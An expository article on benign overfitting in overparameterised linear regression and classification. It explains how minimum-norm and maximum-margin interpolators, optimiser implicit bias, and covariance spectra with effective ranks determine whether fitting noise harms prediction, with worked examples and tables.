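# Benign overfitting in linear models: minimum-norm and maximum-margin interpolators, and the effect of the norm

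## Fitting the data exactly, and how a norm chooses among perfect fits

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data nearly as well as the best model of the same form. Interest in it grew out of neural networks, which can fit even random labels yet often generalise well when trained on real ones. It also occurs in linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of the input coordinates, and mathematicians can analyse it in detail there. A linear model with more weights than training points is overparameterised. It can usually fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, some of which predict well and others badly. Most of the theory selects one of these fits using a norm, a measure of the size of the weight vector, and a different norm can select a fit that predicts much worse.

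### Exact fits of noisy data

The training data are n points, each an input xᵢ with d coordinates and a label yᵢ. In linear regression the labels follow yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w*⟩ + ξᵢ, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, w* is the ground truth and ξᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². An interpolator is a weight vector w with ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ = yᵢ for every i. Its excess risk is the average of ⟨x, w − w*⟩² over new inputs x, which equals its expected squared error on new labels minus the σ² that no predictor can avoid. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as the squared length of Σ^(1/2)(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*. Much of the later theory uses the fact that an error in the weights adds little excess risk if it lies along directions in which the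 inputs hardly vary.

In linear classification, the labels are +1 or −1, the prediction is the sign of ⟨x, w⟩, and noise flips a fraction of the labels. The excess risk is the probability of misclassifying a new point minus that of the best linear classifier. An interpolator matches every training label, including the flipped ones.

If d > n and the inputs are linearly independent, interpolators exist for any labels. Adding a vector orthogonal to all n inputs to an interpolator leaves every training prediction unchanged, so the regression interpolators form an affine space of dimension d − n. Interpolators also exist for classification, because a vector w with ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ = yᵢ = ±1 puts each point on the correct side of the boundary.

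Classical statistics gave good reasons to expect such fits to predict poorly. At every training input, a regression interpolator misses the true value ⟨xᵢ, w*⟩ by exactly the noise ξᵢ. Error also grows as the number of weights approaches the number of points in ordinary least squares. For Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction (isotropic inputs), the expected excess risk with d < n − 1 is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With n = 100, this is 0.11σ² for 10 weights, about σ² for 50, 10σ² for 90 and 98σ² for 98. From these values alone, one would keep d well below n. Adamczak and colleagues recall the classical expectation that a model able to memorise its data should overfit severely, and contrast it with the "double descent" curve, in which test error can fall again as parameters are added beyond the point of exact fit.

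### The smallest-norm fit, worked for one point

The ℓp norm of w is the p-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|^p over its coordinates. It is the sum of the absolute weights for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute weight in the limit p = ∞. The minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator is the vector with the smallest ℓp norm among those that fit the labels exactly.

Each ℓp norm has a dual, the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual norm of an input x is the largest output ⟨x, w⟩ that a weight vector w of ℓp norm 1 can produce, so the larger an input's dual norm, the smaller the ℓp norm of the weights needed to fit a given label.

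For example, suppose the only data point is x = (3, 4), with label 25. The interpolators are then the points on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25.

| Norm minimised | Smallest fit | Its norm | Dual norm of x | 25 divided by the dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 6.25) | 6.25 | ℓ∞: 4 | 6.25 |
| ℓ2 | (3, 4) | 5 | ℓ2: 5 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | (25/7, 25/7) | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 | ℓ1: 7 | 25/7 |

The last column agrees with the third because a vector of ℓp norm c can produce an output of at most c times the dual norm of x. An output of 25 therefore needs a norm of at least 25 divided by that dual norm, and the fits in the table attain this bound. The ℓ1 norm concentrates the weight on the larger coordinate, where each unit of weight adds the most output. The ℓ2 norm distributes the weight in proportion to the input. The ℓ∞ norm spreads it evenly, because once one coordinate has a weight of 25/7, the other can rise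 to the same level without increasing the norm. Intermediate values of p give fits between these. For positive inputs, the best wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ raised to the power q − 1. With p = 1.5 the fit is about (2.47, 4.40), and with p = 1.1 it is about (0.34, 6.00), which is close to the ℓ1 fit.

With many points, the same reasoning shows that the smallest ℓp norm of an exact fit equals the largest value of λ₁y₁ + … + λₙyₙ over all coefficients λ for which the vector λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ has ℓq norm at most 1. With one point, λ can be at most 1 over the dual norm of x in absolute value, which gives the table's last column. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this dual form, since no closed formula exists for most norms other than ℓ2.

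In classification, multiplying w by a positive number leaves all the predicted signs unchanged, so comparing norms means nothing until something fixes the scale. The maximum-ℓp-margin classifier is the vector of smallest ℓp norm with yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ at least 1 on every training point. Equivalently, it maximises the margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ divided by the ℓp norm of w. For the single point (3, 4) with label +1, the best directions are those in the table, and the best margins are the dual norms 4, 5 and 7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the margin picks out one of infinitely many solutions with zero training error, as the smallest norm does in regression. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual reason why this solution should predict well, which is that classical bounds on test error improve as the margin grows. Flipped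 labels tend to shrink the margin, though, so noisy data need a separate argument.

### Which algorithm finds which fit

The norm can determine which perfect fit is chosen without being part of the objective. A training algorithm that minimises only the training error still ends at one particular perfect fit, and researchers call this tendency the algorithm's implicit bias.

Gradient descent on the squared loss is the simplest case. Each step adds a multiple of x to w, in proportion to the residual, so from w = 0 in the example above every iterate is a multiple of (3, 4). With a step size of 0.02, the first two iterates are (1.5, 2) and (2.25, 3). Each step halves the residual, and the iterates converge to (3, 4), the smallest-ℓ2 fit. Gradient descent started at (7, 1) stays there because that point already fits the label. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar,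 Lee and colleagues, 2018) states that if the iterates reach zero loss, they reach the interpolator closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance, which is the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator when the start is zero. This is because every gradient is a combination of the inputs, so the iterates stay in the starting point plus the span of the data, and the only interpolator in that set is the closest one. From a start at zero, the result also holds with momentum and when gradients are computed on random subsets of the data.

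Mirror descent can be used for other norms. It applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights. The user picks a smooth and strictly convex function ψ, called the potential, and the update is ∇ψ(new w) = ∇ψ(old w) − η∇L(old w), where L is the loss and η the step size. Half the squared ℓ2 norm gives back gradient descent. In mirror descent, ∇ψ(w) stays in the span of the data, rather than w itself. Gunasekar and colleagues deduce, for strongly convex ψ, that a run which starts at the minimiser of ψ and converges to an interpolator reaches the interpolator with the smallest potential. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, showed that mirror descent on linear models does converge to an interpolator when the loss is convex, is zero at a perfect fit and nowhere else, and the step is small enough that ψ − ηLᵢ stays convex for the loss Lᵢ of each data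 point. Adamczak and colleagues list potentials that yield the minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator, which are half the squared ℓp norm for 1 < p ≤ 2 and the p-th power of the norm divided by p for p ≥ 2.

This theory does not cover the ℓ1 norm, because that norm is neither differentiable nor strictly convex. Azizan and Hassibi approximated it with the ℓ1.1 norm on a noiseless problem with 50 equations and 100 unknown weights, 10 of which were non-zero in the true solution, and mirror descent recovered the true weights after about 10,000 steps. The ℓ∞ norm also lacks both properties, so the theory can only approximate it with an ℓp norm for large finite p.

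Steepest descent is a more direct way to seek the interpolator of smallest norm, but it does not always reach it. At each step it moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given norm. In the ℓ1 norm that means changing only the coordinate with the largest partial derivative in absolute value (coordinate descent), and in the ℓ∞ norm it means moving every coordinate by the same amount, with the direction set by the sign of its derivative (sign descent). On the one-point example, started from zero, coordinate descent ends at (0, 6.25) and sign descent at (25/7, 25/7), which are the interpolators of smallest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norm. With two points, steepest descent can end at a different interpolator. Gunasekar and colleagues took the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) with labels 1 and 10 and ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on the squared loss. The fit it reached depended on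 the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the interpolator nearest the start in that norm. Coordinate descent can likewise finish at a fit whose ℓ1 norm is not the smallest. This matters for how well motivated the ℓ∞ case is in regression. Barzilai and Shamir motivate it by Adam and sign descent, but the theorem on Adam that they cite, by Chenyang Zhang and colleagues, concerns classification.

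Steepest descent behaves far better on separable classification data. The usual losses, the exponential loss e^(−y⟨x,w⟩) and the logistic loss, never reach zero at any finite w, so training makes the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with the exponential loss, any norm, any starting point and bounded, sufficiently small steps, steepest descent converges to the maximum margin in that norm. Let γ be the largest margin of any classifier of norm 1. The proof uses the fact that the gradient's dual norm is at least γ times the loss, so the loss shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ) for every unit of distance the weights travel. After a large distance D, the loss is of order e^(−γD). Every training point must then satisfy yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ ≥ γD minus a constant, while the norm of w is at most about D, so the ratio of the smallest yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩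 to the norm of w tends to γ. The starting point and the early steps affect only the constant.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) gave a sharper result for gradient descent itself in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. For any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, any starting point, and a fixed step size below a limit set by the data, they show that w after t steps is ŵ log t plus a remainder of much smaller order, where ŵ is the maximum-ℓ2-margin vector. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the best margin falls only like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* shows that with polynomial tails the direction still converges, but to the optimum of a smoothed version of the margin. It also obtains much faster margin rates for exponential tails by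 using step sizes that grow exponentially. *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently* (2022) studies the counterpart for mirror descent on classification data.

Boosting is the oldest example. AdaBoost builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules and adds weight to one rule per round. This is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with the rules' outputs as coordinates. With its standard step sizes, AdaBoost sometimes does not maximise the ℓ1 margin, contrary to what one would expect. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, showed that smaller steps fix this. For the exponential loss, rules with outputs between −1 and 1, and a particular cautious step rule scaled down by a factor ν, the margin after t rounds is at least γ(1 − ν/2) − ln(n)/(tνγ), where γ is the best possible ℓ1 margin. With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and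 ν = 0.1, about 138,000 rounds guarantee a margin of 0.09. On an 8 × 8 example where AdaBoost is known to miss the maximum margin, Telgarsky's runs reached it once the shrinkage factor fell below roughly 0.92.

Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, coordinate by coordinate. When the gradient changes slowly the quotient is close to +1 or −1, and Adam resembles sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that its direction does attain the maximum ℓ∞ margin, under these conditions:

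- the data are separable, and every step uses the full training set;
- the average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as the average of gradients;
- no coordinate of the first gradient is zero;
- the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum diverges, for instance as t^(−a) with a between 0 and 1;
- the algorithm omits the small stability constant ε that practical versions add to the denominator.

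Their bound on the margin gap is best near a = 2/3, where it falls roughly like t^(−1/3), against 1/log t for gradient descent.

The omitted constant ε changes the limit. Once the gradients fall far below ε, the division only rescales them and Adam becomes gradient descent, which moves towards the maximum ℓ2 margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) estimates how long this takes for small ε. With step sizes t^(−a) and a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order [log(1/ε)]^(1/(1−a)), when the classifier still nearly maximises the ℓ∞ margin. A fixed improvement towards the maximum ℓ2 margin then takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, for a = 1/2 and PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the first stage takes about 340 steps and the second takes some power of 10⁸ steps.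 The exponent has not been determined, but the gap is wide enough that the ℓ∞ margin probably describes most full-batch runs better.

Batch size can change which margin Adam maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam without ε, using one example per step in a fixed cycle. If all coordinates of each input have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), and the loss goes to zero under suitably shrinking steps, this version of Adam converges to the maximum-ℓ2-margin direction. Full-batch Adam on the same data converges to the maximum-ℓ∞-margin direction. On general data, the limit of per-sample Adam depends on the data set. Sign descent with momentum close enough to 1 keeps the ℓ∞ bias at every batch size.

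### Three grades of overfitting, and the covariance spectrum

Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of the interpolator goes to zero as the sample size grows, tempered if it converges to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. A classifier's error cannot exceed one, so in classification overfitting is catastrophic if the classifier does no better than guessing. A method whose excess risk goes to zero is called consistent, so benign overfitting means that the interpolator is consistent despite the noise.

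All three kinds of overfitting can occur when w* = 0, so that the labels are pure noise, and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian with variance 1. The minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator then has expected excess risk σ²n/(d − n − 1) for d > n + 1, which is the least-squares formula with n and d swapped. The risk falls as d grows because the noise is spread over more dimensions. With d = n + 2 the risk is nσ², which is catastrophic. With d = 2n it approaches σ², which is tempered, and with d = n² it vanishes like σ²/n, which is benign.

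With isotropic inputs, the smallest-ℓ2 fit retains on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of a non-zero w*, so it loses most of the signal when d is much larger than n. Benign overfitting in regression therefore usually needs inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariance spectrum is the list of the inputs' variances along their principal directions, from largest to smallest.

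One example has n = 100 and a spectrum of two variances equal to 1 followed by 10,000 equal to 0.0001. Each input has a squared length of about 1 along the small directions, but the inner product of two different inputs there is only about 0.01 in size. Adding ξᵢ times the small part of xᵢ to the weights, for every i, therefore shifts the prediction at each training point by about that point's own noise. At a new point it adds a hundred random contributions of size 0.01σ, which sum to about 0.1σ, for an excess risk of about 0.01σ². In the large directions, there are only two weights to learn from the 100 points. Barzilai and Shamir call the large directions the signal block and the small ones the noise-fitting block. The algorithm does not use this split, which is only part of the analysis.

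Now let the variances be 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the first 100 directions form the signal block, the rest have a total variance of about 0.01, most of it in the first few hundred. The same rough calculation gives an excess risk of a third of σ² from the noise-fitting block alone. With n = 10,000 the result is also a third, so this spectrum leads to tempered overfitting. Fitting the noise harmlessly requires a long tail of directions with similar variance, and the effective rank measures how many of those there are.

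The spectrum alone does not determine how well an interpolator predicts. Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 noisy points with 2,000 coordinates cos(jz)/j, where z is uniform between 0 and π, so the variances fall like 1/j² as in the last example. The labels were cos(3z) plus noise of variance 0.1, so the true weights are 3 on the third coordinate and zero everywhere else, the kind of solution that a small ℓ1 norm favours. The minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator nevertheless predicted much worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ones.

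## Regression with the smallest Euclidean norm

The ℓ2 norm has the best understood interpolator, because linear algebra gives an explicit formula for it. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y the vector of labels. The smallest interpolator ŵ has no component orthogonal to all the inputs, since removing such a component would shorten ŵ and leave every training prediction unchanged. It is therefore a combination of the inputs, ŵ = Xᵀa for some vector a of n coefficients. An exact fit requires XXᵀa = y, and so

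ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products between training inputs, and most of the theory comes down to its eigenvalues.

Putting y = Xw* + ξ into the formula splits the error in the weights:

ŵ − w* = −(I − P)w* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ,

where P is the projection onto the span of the inputs. The vector (I − P)w* is the part of the ground truth orthogonal to every input. It has no effect on the training labels, so the estimator sets it to zero. The remaining vector is the smallest fit of the noise alone. Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is the sum of two quantities:

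- the bias, or signal lost, which is the squared length of Σ^(1/2)(I − P)w*;
- the variance, or noise absorbed, which is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

### Isotropic inputs and double descent

With isotropic inputs, Σ is the identity, and the fit keeps on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*, because the inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and d grow together so that d/n approaches a constant γ. For γ above 1 they proved that

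bias → ‖w*‖²(1 − 1/γ) and variance → σ²/(γ − 1).

The result assumes that the coordinates are independent and have slightly more than four finite moments, but they need not be Gaussian. For γ below 1, the estimator is ordinary least squares, which has no bias and a variance of σ²γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 2, the fit misses half of the squared length of w*, and noise adds σ² to the test error. At γ = 50, noise adds only 0.02σ², but the fit misses 98% of the squared length. The table below takes ‖w*‖² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last column is for ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a constant times ‖w‖², with the best possible constant.

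| d/n | Signal lost | Noise absorbed | Excess risk of the smallest-ℓ2 fit | Excess risk of the best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

The excess risk of the smallest-ℓ2 fit rises sharply near d = n and then falls again as d grows, which is the simplest form of double descent. The second fall occurs because the noise term shrinks as the fit spreads the noise over more coordinates. Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in machine learning in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper about three decades earlier.

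The second descent does not lead to benign overfitting here. For d > n, the risk in the table falls to a minimum of 3.47 at about γ = 1.8, then climbs towards 5, the risk of predicting zero for every input. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (‖w*‖² ≤ σ²), the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every γ above 1. Reducing the noise term to εσ² requires γ = 1 + 1/ε, which loses ‖w*‖²/(1 + ε) of the signal, or about 95% of it when ε = 0.05.

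The second descent can reach a lower risk than the first when extra coordinates carry new information. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) compares models that use a random selection of many weakly useful coordinates with "prescient" models that take the most useful ones first. Hastie and colleagues studied labels that depend partly on coordinates missing from the model. Adding coordinates then reduces both the approximation error and the variance, and if the approximation error is large enough, the lowest risk can lie beyond d = n.

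In their latent-space model, every input coordinate is a noisy reading of a small number of hidden variables, and the label depends on the same variables. More coordinates give a better estimate of the hidden variables, and for natural parameter choices the risk keeps falling as γ grows. At large γ the best ridge penalty is zero, whereas with isotropic inputs some positive penalty always beats the interpolator. This is because the latent-space inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the label.

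### The least that an exact fit can cost

Some cost of fitting noise is unavoidable for every interpolator, whichever norm selects it. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, worked out the risk of the best conceivable interpolator, which one could find only by knowing w* in advance. Let v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*), so that the excess risk is ‖v‖², and let B = XΣ^(−1/2) be the inputs rescaled to variance 1 in every direction. A weight vector w fits the labels exactly if and only if Bv = ξ. The shortest such v has squared length

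ξᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ξ,

and no interpolator can have a smaller excess risk.

For Gaussian inputs with d > 4n, the eigenvalues of BBᵀ lie between (√d − 2√n)² and (√d + 2√n)² with probability exponentially close to 1. The minimum error added by fitting the noise is therefore of order σ²n/d. With n = 100, d = 10,000 and a noise vector of typical length, this minimum is between 0.007σ² and 0.016σ². The rescaling removes Σ from the calculation, so the bound holds for Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance. For less regular inputs such as random Fourier features, Muthukumar and colleagues proved a lower bound that is weaker by a factor of ln n.

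If d is a fixed multiple of n, the test error from fitting noise does not vanish as n grows, so benign overfitting requires d to grow faster than n. On isotropic data with w* = 0, the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator has the smallest test error of any interpolator. When w* is non-zero, it loses most of the signal unless the inputs vary much more in a few directions than in the rest.

### Effective ranks and the main theorem

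Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined which covariance spectra make overfitting benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. For each k, they define two effective ranks of the tail that remains after the k largest variances:

- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}, the total variance of the tail divided by its largest variance;
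- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …), the squared total divided by the sum of squares.

For a tail of m equal variances, the effective ranks r_k and R_k both equal m. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For the spectrum 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, r_k is about k and R_k is about 3k, so the infinite tail behaves as if it had only a few times k directions.

Next, let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The k* largest variances form the signal block, and k* is the point at which the tail becomes long enough to handle n noisy labels. The theorem has two cases. If k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, or if no k qualifies, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise, up to constants and with high probability,

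excess risk ≤ ‖w*‖² λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n} + σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

with a further term that shrinks like 1/√n and depends on the desired probability. The expected excess risk is also at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so the noise term is exact up to constants. The constants depend on how heavy the tails of the input distribution are, and the theorem does not give their values.

The bound on the signal term is nearly tight in a weaker sense. Suppose the data are Gaussian, the noise variance is ‖w*‖²λ₁, and r₀ exceeds a constant times n log(1 + r₀). Then for any given length there is a ground truth w* of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times ‖w*‖²λ₁ with probability at least 1/4. The excess risk may be much smaller for other ground truths of the same length.

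Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign, after scaling the largest variance to 1, if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small compared with the number of points and the signal survives;
- k*/n, so that there are few directions in the signal block;
- n/R_{k*}, so that the tail has many more directions of similar variance than there are noisy labels.

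The conditions conflict when the inputs are isotropic. All d variances are then 1, so r₀ = R₀ = d. The condition for the noise requires d/n to go to infinity, and the condition for the signal requires d/n to go to zero.

### The tail as a ridge penalty

The proof shows how an unpenalised exact fit can behave like a penalised one. Split the columns of X into the k directions of largest variance, X_S, and the tail, X_N, so that XXᵀ = X_S X_Sᵀ + X_N X_Nᵀ. Let s be the total variance of the tail. If the tail is long, the tail parts of the inputs all have squared length about s and are nearly orthogonal, as in the earlier example with 10,000 small variances, so X_N X_Nᵀ is close to s times the identity. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, except with probability exponentially small in n, every eigenvalue of X_N X_Nᵀ lies between s/c − cnλ_{k+1} and c(s + nλ_{k+1}) for a constant c. Once r_k ≥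 bn, the term nλ_{k+1} is small compared with s, and all n eigenvalues equal s up to a constant factor.

Treat X_N X_Nᵀ as s times the identity. The weights in the signal block are then

ŵ_S = X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + sI)⁻¹y,

which is the formula for ridge regression on those k coordinates alone, with penalty s. Nobody added a penalty to the objective. It comes from the low-variance coordinates.

Ridge regression leaves a residual at each training point, and the tail makes up the difference. The tail weights are X_Nᵀa, where each coefficient aᵢ is the i-th residual divided by s. At training point i they add about s·aᵢ to the prediction, which is exactly the missing amount. At a new input, they add n small terms with random signs. With residuals of size about σ, the squared sum of these terms averages

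(nσ²/s²)(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …) = σ²n/R_k.

The directions in the signal block cost about σ²/n each, as in ordinary regression, for a total of σ²k/n.

This calculation also shows why k* is the right place to split the spectrum. A direction of variance λ adds σ²/n to the risk if it belongs to the signal block and σ²nλ²/s² if it belongs to the tail. It therefore adds less in the signal block when λ > s/n and less in the tail when λ < s/n, and k* marks this threshold up to the constant b. Bartlett and colleagues prove that moving any of the first k* directions into the tail does not lower the total, up to constants. They also show that if r_k < bn, the noise adds at least about σ²(k + 1)/n to the risk. This gives the negative half of the theorem, since the noise adds risk of order σ² when r_k is still below bn at k = n/c.

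The bound on the signal term, or bias, has a shorter proof. Subtracting XᵀX/n from Σ in the formula for the bias does not change its value, because (I − P)Xᵀ = 0. The bias is therefore at most ‖w*‖² times the largest error, over all directions, in estimating the variance of the inputs from n points. By known results, this error is about λ₁√(r₀/n).

### Which spectra qualify

Bartlett and colleagues applied the three conditions to several families of spectra. The table gives their results, together with the isotropic case.

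| Variances | Benign exactly when |
|---|---|
| 1, repeated d times | never |
| i^(−α) for all i, with α above 1 | never |
| 1/(i log^β(i + 1)) for all i | β > 1 |
| i^(−(1+αₙ)) for all i, where αₙ may change with n | αₙ → 0 and nαₙ → ∞ |
| i^(−α) for i up to d, with α between 0 and 1 | d/n → ∞ and d/n^(1/(1−α)) → 0 |
| roughly e^(−i/τ) plus a small constant ε, for i up to d | d/n → ∞, dε/n → 0 and log(n/(dε))/n → 0 |

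With infinitely many coordinates and a covariance that stays the same as n grows, very few spectra give benign overfitting. A power law i^(−α) with α above 1 has r_k of order k, so k* is proportional to n and the overfitting is at best tempered. With α at or below 1, the variances sum to infinity and the signal condition fails. The spectra 1/(i log^β i) with β above 1 decay just fast enough for the sum to be finite, and their r_k is about k ln k/(β − 1), so k* is of order n/ln n. Overfitting is then benign, but both noise terms shrink like 1/ln n, so going from a thousand points to a million only halves them.

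Overfitting is benign for a much wider range of spectra when the dimension is large but finite. For variances i^(−1/2), it is benign if d grows faster than n and slower than n². When the variances decay exponentially, as e^(−i/τ), overfitting is not benign because r_k is bounded by a constant, but adding a little isotropic noise to every coordinate makes it benign. The total variance of the added noise, dε, must be small compared with n but not exponentially small. Then k* is about τ ln(n/(dε)), plus a constant. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that high but finite dimension is the typical setting for benign overfitting in regression, and infinite dimension an exceptional one.

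### Five signal coordinates and a million small ones

For example, suppose there are n = 100 data points, each with five coordinates of variance 1 that carry the signal and a tail of one million coordinates of variance 0.00001 that have no effect on the label. The tail variances sum to s = 10.

The effective ranks put the split at k* = 5, even if the constant b is as large as 10,000. For k from 0 to 4, r_k is between 11 and 15, well below n, while r₅ is 10/0.00001, or one million. R₅ is also one million, so the noise term in the theorem is σ²(5/100 + 100/1,000,000), or about 0.05σ², up to constants. Nearly all of that is the usual error from estimating five weights from 100 points. Absorbing the noise of the 100 labels in the tail adds only 0.0001σ².

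A ridge penalty approximates the fit to the signal very well here. The eigenvalues of the tail matrix X_N X_Nᵀ lie between about 9.8 and 10.2, so the penalty is almost exactly 10. The diagonal entries of XᵀX for the five signal coordinates are about 100, so the fit multiplies their weights by about 100/110. Each weight loses about one eleventh of its value, which gives a squared bias of about 0.008 per unit of squared weight.

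Suppose all five signal weights are 1 and σ² = 1. The bias is then about 0.041. The shrinkage also reduces the noise in the five weights from 0.05 to about 0.041, and the total excess risk is about 0.083. Predicting zero has an excess risk of 5. Someone who knew which five coordinates mattered could run least squares on them alone, without fitting the noise, and get an excess risk of 5/94, or 0.053. The perfect fit with a million useless coordinates has a higher risk than that, but it is close, and it can be computed without knowing where the signal is.

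The theorem's signal term can also be loose. In this example r₀ = 15, so the term is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 per unit of squared weight, ignoring constants. The true bias is nearly fifty times smaller.

### Ridge penalties, including negative ones

If the tail supplies a penalty s, an explicit penalty τ adds to it, so the weights in the signal block are those of ridge regression with penalty s + τ. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), which studies classification, uses an effective rank with τ added to the total variance of the tail. A small τ can therefore make a spectrum whose own tail is too short behave like a benign one.

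A tiny penalty can greatly reduce the error from noise. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) considers variances that decay like e^(−γi), with γ = n^(−1/3), and a penalty of about n·e^(−n^(1/3)). For n = 1,000,000, the variances shrink by 1% from one direction to the next, and the penalty is about 4 × 10⁻³⁸. Every r_k is about 100, far less than n, so the error from noise in an exact fit is of order σ². With the penalty, the paper's bound on this error is of order 0.01σ², and it goes to zero as n grows.

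The tail can also penalize too much, and then a negative penalty τ reduces the risk. Tsigler and Bartlett proved this for a covariance with a few large variances and a long flat tail. In high enough dimension, their upper bound on the risk with a negative τ is below their lower bound with τ = 0.

In the example with a million small coordinates, if the signal weights are 1 and σ² = 1, the best penalty is about 1 rather than 10. Choosing τ = −7 lowers the effective penalty to 3. By the same rough calculation as before, the bias falls from 0.041 to 0.004, while the noise in the five signal weights rises to 0.047 and the noise from the tail rises to 0.001. The total falls from 0.083 to about 0.052. This fit no longer interpolates, because at each training point the small coordinates add back more than three times the residual left by the signal weights. It still predicts new data better than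 the exact fit. This suggests that the damage in such data comes mostly from shrinking the signal, since the noise is spread over a million coordinates.

How much worse the interpolator is than the best ridge fit is a separate question. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that if some small k has R_k large relative to n, the interpolator is nearly as good as ridge regression with the best penalty, whether or not ridge regression can learn the target. In the isotropic table, at d/n = 50, both have an excess risk of 4.92. Overfitting adds almost no risk there, but only because neither method has learned much of the signal.

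### Where the signal lies

The conditions of Bartlett and colleagues involve the ground truth only through its length. Tsigler and Bartlett replaced their signal term with one that depends on how w* is distributed over the principal directions. Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, then proved a matching lower bound. Tsigler and Bartlett's own lower bound on the bias was for a randomly drawn signal, whereas Lecué and Shang's applies to each w* separately. Write w*ᵢ for the component of w* along the i-th principal direction, and s for the total variance beyond k*. Up to constants, the excess risk is the sum of four terms:

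- σ²k*/n, the cost of estimating the weights in the signal block;
- σ²n/R_{k*}, the cost of absorbing noise in the tail;
- (s/n)² times the sum of (w*ᵢ)²/λᵢ over the signal block, the loss from shrinkage;
- the sum of λᵢ(w*ᵢ)² over the tail, which is the whole contribution of the tail to the true labels.

For Gaussian data, overfitting with the smallest ℓ2 norm is benign if and only if all four go to zero. In the example, the shrinkage term is (10/100)² = 0.01 per unit of squared weight, close to the 0.008 found directly.

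Because of the tail term, w* can have a large norm without adding much excess risk. If each of the million small coordinates has a true weight of 0.01, the squared norm of these weights is 100, and the older bound becomes at least 39 before constants. Yet together these weights contribute only 0.001 to the variance of the labels, and the excess risk rises by about that much. True weights of 1 on the same coordinates would contribute 10, and the fit would lose practically all of it. The spectrum is the same in both cases, and only the position and size of the signal differ. Adamczak and colleagues describe this requirement on the signal as alignment between the signal and the features. It also distinguishes the latent-space model from isotropic data.

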